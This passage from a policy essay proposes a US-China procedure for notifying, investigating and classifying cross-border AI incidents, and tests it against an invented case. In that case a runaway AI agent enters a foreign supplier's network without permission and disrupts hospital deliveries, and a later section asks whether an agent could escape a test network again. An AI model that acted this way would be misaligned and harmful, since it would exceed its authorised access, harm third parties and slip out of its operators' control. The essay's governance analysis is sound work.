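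Sending military incidents through another channel would be much safer than excluding them. China and the United States already plan a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a military hotline for AI incidents.

Suppose the system is civilian again but runs on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and operate. A company in A made the model, and nobody knows who used it against the supplier. China Daily quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning that such models "cannot be recalled once released" and that their misuse is harder to trace. A may truly have nothing to report. It could also argue that it is not the notifying party, because the operator might live in a third country. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that it is similarly difficult to tell whether harm is attributable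 to an AI system or to its user, owner or manufacturer.

Neutral experts would have no developer's log to read, so they would have to guess the answer to the first of the eight questions. Joint inquiry works better here than in the original case because neither government is accused and A can ask its cloud companies who rented the server. The investigators might still find nothing. According to *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, some influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems, and only intelligence agencies and journalists detected them.

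Finally, suppose the operator is known but A suspects that B invented or exaggerated the slowdown to get the developer's logs. B controls the evidence of harm, just as A controls the evidence about the agent. A definition that starts from what the victim can observe would therefore help a dishonest B as well as an honest one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* raises a related danger, that somebody might cause incidents on purpose to stop governments from relaxing limits on AI.

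Self-judgment protects A best against a false claim, because A can withhold the logs. Neutral experts could also protect A, with less harm to an honest B, by reading both sides' records and reporting only their conclusions. They could also check the claim with people who had no part in making it. If the ordering system slowed for six hours, dozens of hospitals should have late deliveries and a record of unusual phone calls.

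### A combined procedure

Each method fails at a different point, so using them in sequence makes sense. The combination below comes from an analysis of the invented case, and no government has agreed to anything like it.

1. A government sends a provisional notice within 24 hours of learning that an AI agent operating from its territory has entered a network in the other country without permission. It also sends one within 24 hours of learning that an intrusion from the other country has disrupted an essential service for more than an hour, even if it does not know whether AI was involved.
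2. Once either notice arrives, both governments tell the organisations involved to preserve their records.
3. Engineers from both sides hold a call within the next 24 hours. They discuss whether the activity has stopped, how the intruder got in and who else may be exposed, but not who is to blame.
4. If the governments still disagree on day 15 about whether the event was a serious AI incident, either can put the question to neutral experts from a roster agreed in advance. The experts give their opinion by day 60.
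5. Each government judges for itself which details to withhold, but it must state what kind of detail is missing and why. It cannot use this right to withhold the notice.

The notice would be a short form giving the time of the intrusion, the kind of organisation affected, a number to call and whether the activity was continuing. Sending it would not concede anything about the cause, who was to blame or whether the agreement covered the incident. Al-Sayed thinks that using short, fixed messages for AI, as the nuclear centres do, would also help by making governments start thinking about technical and organisational questions they might otherwise put off.

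Each trigger in the first step depends on facts the sender can see. On Monday night B knows about the login and the slowdown, so it sends a notice without waiting to find out about the agent. On Tuesday A passes the notice to its AI and cloud companies, and the developer recognises its own traffic. A must then send a notice too, even if it calls the event an ordinary fault, because an agent entered a foreign network without permission.

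By Wednesday the engineers have talked, the agent has stopped and B can warn other suppliers to install the update. The governments may still disagree about the label, but that no longer delays the warning. On day 15 they may decide that the label doesn't matter enough to call in experts. It probably would matter enough if a serious AI incident required a full report or compensation.

A could still break the rules by saying nothing about the agent, but its silence would be harder to excuse later because the trigger leaves little to interpret.

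The order also helps if the facts are different. If nobody knows who operated the model, B's notice starts the search. If A suspects B of inventing the harm, it can ask to see the supplier's records before sharing its own. Up to that point, A has revealed only that an agent was involved. A military version would need its own communication line and a deadline of minutes rather than hours. Even then, a government that had ordered the intrusion would not admit it.

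Preserving the records is the step governments would most easily forget. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* describes a similar rule in the EU's draft guidance, which forbids a company under investigation to change its AI system in a way that could affect the later analysis unless it tells the authorities. The developer in A should fix its agent at once, but it can keep a copy of the old version.

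Of the published proposals, Elmgren and Koh's is the closest to this combination. They recommend a narrow, civilian-run channel between the United States and China for technical facts, which the two governments would exercise through routine exchanges. They also leave out attribution. But they would make notices voluntary, and their definition is much narrower. A narrow definition should be easier to negotiate and leaves less room for political quarrels, but nobody can tell on the first day whether an event will need a large-scale response. A lower threshold would also provide some of the routine use they want.

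*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* also calls for voluntary, confidential reports followed by a joint review. The reviewers would be developers from both countries, who would understand the evidence but also learn about their competitors' failures. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body informed by the two countries' military maritime talks. Regular meetings could prepare the engineers for their calls, but China suspended the maritime talks in 2022, which shows the risk of relying on meetings alone.

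All of this depends on companies telling their governments about incidents. Al-Sayed calls the nuclear model "pointless" without state regulation of AI companies. She also worries that a channel between governments could hide failures for which the developer is responsible. Publishing a yearly count of notices, with the names of the companies whose agents caused them, would reduce that risk but would also make companies less willing to report incidents.

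### Four objections

Opponents in Washington would probably raise espionage as their first objection. The Straits Times reported that on 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output, and that China called the accusation groundless. Later that month, Trump said of sharing AI with China, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

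The provisional notice contains very little that a spy would want, because it does not name the model, describe its abilities or include logs. The sender decides what to add later. B would still learn something from the timing, such as how long A's companies take to notice a runaway agent. A could only avoid revealing that by leaving B to guess who had broken into the supplier.

A low threshold would also produce false alarms, and the triggers above would catch many ordinary crimes. The burden depends on how much work each notice requires. If B's office receives 60 notices a month and spends 15 minutes reading each, that takes 15 hours. If it asks for a call about one notice in ten, its engineers hold six calls a month. Reading 6,000 notices a month would take 1,500 hours, or about nine full-time staff, and the governments would have to raise the threshold. They could borrow measures from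 the EU's rules for banks, which Gomez and colleagues describe as an intermediate approach. Those rules use the share of users affected, the number of countries involved and the length of the disruption. The supplier could measure all of these without knowing anything about the agent.

The sovereignty objection is stronger against the fourth step than against the first. A duty to send a short notice resembles the one that the United States and China accepted for nuclear accidents, but both would find it much harder to let a panel of foreigners interpret an agreement for them. In 2015, the two governments promised not to support the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel argues in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that this promise depended on intent, which neither side trusts the other to judge.

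The experts should therefore not judge intent. They could report whether an agent was responsible, whether the event met the definition and whether the records they saw contained an order to enter the supplier's network. Their opinion would be advisory, and each government would still control its own secrets. A government that finds even this too much could accept the first three steps and refuse the fourth. It would give up a way to settle how the event is classified, but B would still get its warning.

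The last objection is that a procedure may cause delay in a crisis or go unused. Elmgren and Koh report that calls on the hotline between Beijing and Washington went unanswered after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a collision between military aircraft in 2001. Calls on the separate defence line need 48 hours' notice. Kimmel recalls that when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried that line and China's military did not connect the call.

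A written notice doesn't require anyone to answer the phone, and a duty officer could authorize it without waiting for senior officials, who may be reluctant to speak to a rival before they know what their own side has done. B could still disconnect the supplier or close the gap immediately. But B could not count on A's engineers joining a call during a wider confrontation, and a call on day 3 would be useless in a military crisis lasting minutes.

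### What the two governments could do without a treaty

The US–China channel of September 2026 looks like a politically binding promise, which a government makes publicly without accepting a legal obligation. Much of the combined procedure could fit within that channel.

| Step | Is a political promise enough? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional notice | Yes | Staff on duty at all hours, and domestic rules that make companies report |
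| Keeping records | Partly | Domestic law or contracts that bind companies |
| Technical call | Yes | Engineers with permission to speak |
| Neutral experts | Only case by case | Advance consent, and access to companies' records |
| Reasons for withholding details | Yes | A treaty, if a court is to review the reasons |

The two governments could start by choosing which agencies will represent them. Elmgren and Koh suggest pairing the State Department with the Commerce Department's AI testing centre on the American side, and the foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration on the Chinese side. Each pair would combine diplomats with people who understand the technology. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo said the work would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could operate through existing AI safety institutions.

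They could then agree on the form, exchange test messages and practise with an invented case. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends frequent contact between technical experts in both governments, as a regular exchange rather than a negotiation over concessions. Calls about minor intrusions would fit that description.

Some evidence suggests these modest steps are possible. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China to rate 12 topics for an AI dialogue. They gave only two a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software, which is close to what the engineers would discuss on a call. The sample is very small, and everyone in it came from one side's government and knew Kimmel professionally. At Shenzhen in November the two presidents promised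 more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

### The same steps in a dispute over an audit

Suppose three months later B asks to inspect the developer's test network, to see whether an agent could escape again. A and B have a separate agreement on auditing AI systems, but A says this agreement does not cover systems still in testing.

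The order would have to change so that the neutral experts come in before the inspection, rather than after the engineers have failed to agree. A can give notice of an incident before anyone decides whether the agreement applies, because doing so is little burden. Giving inspectors access to a test network is much more burdensome, and A cannot take back what they have seen.

B would begin by submitting a written request that gives its reasons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher and co-authors, would similarly allow inspections of suspected sites only "upon credible information". Once B made the request, the developer would have to preserve its records and hand over hashes of its logs. The engineers would then talk, and A might satisfy B by describing the repair.

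If that failed, the neutral experts would have to decide within days whether the agreement covered the test network, using B's reasons and a general description of the network from A. If they said yes, inspectors would enter under managed access. A would decide which equipment and records to hide, but not whether the inspectors came in, just as it could withhold details of an incident but would still have to give notice of it. The inspectors would pass on only what the agreement required, as the draft treaty also provides. In this case, they might report whether an agent could still reach the internet from the test network. If A kept them out or hid too much, they would report that they could not tell.
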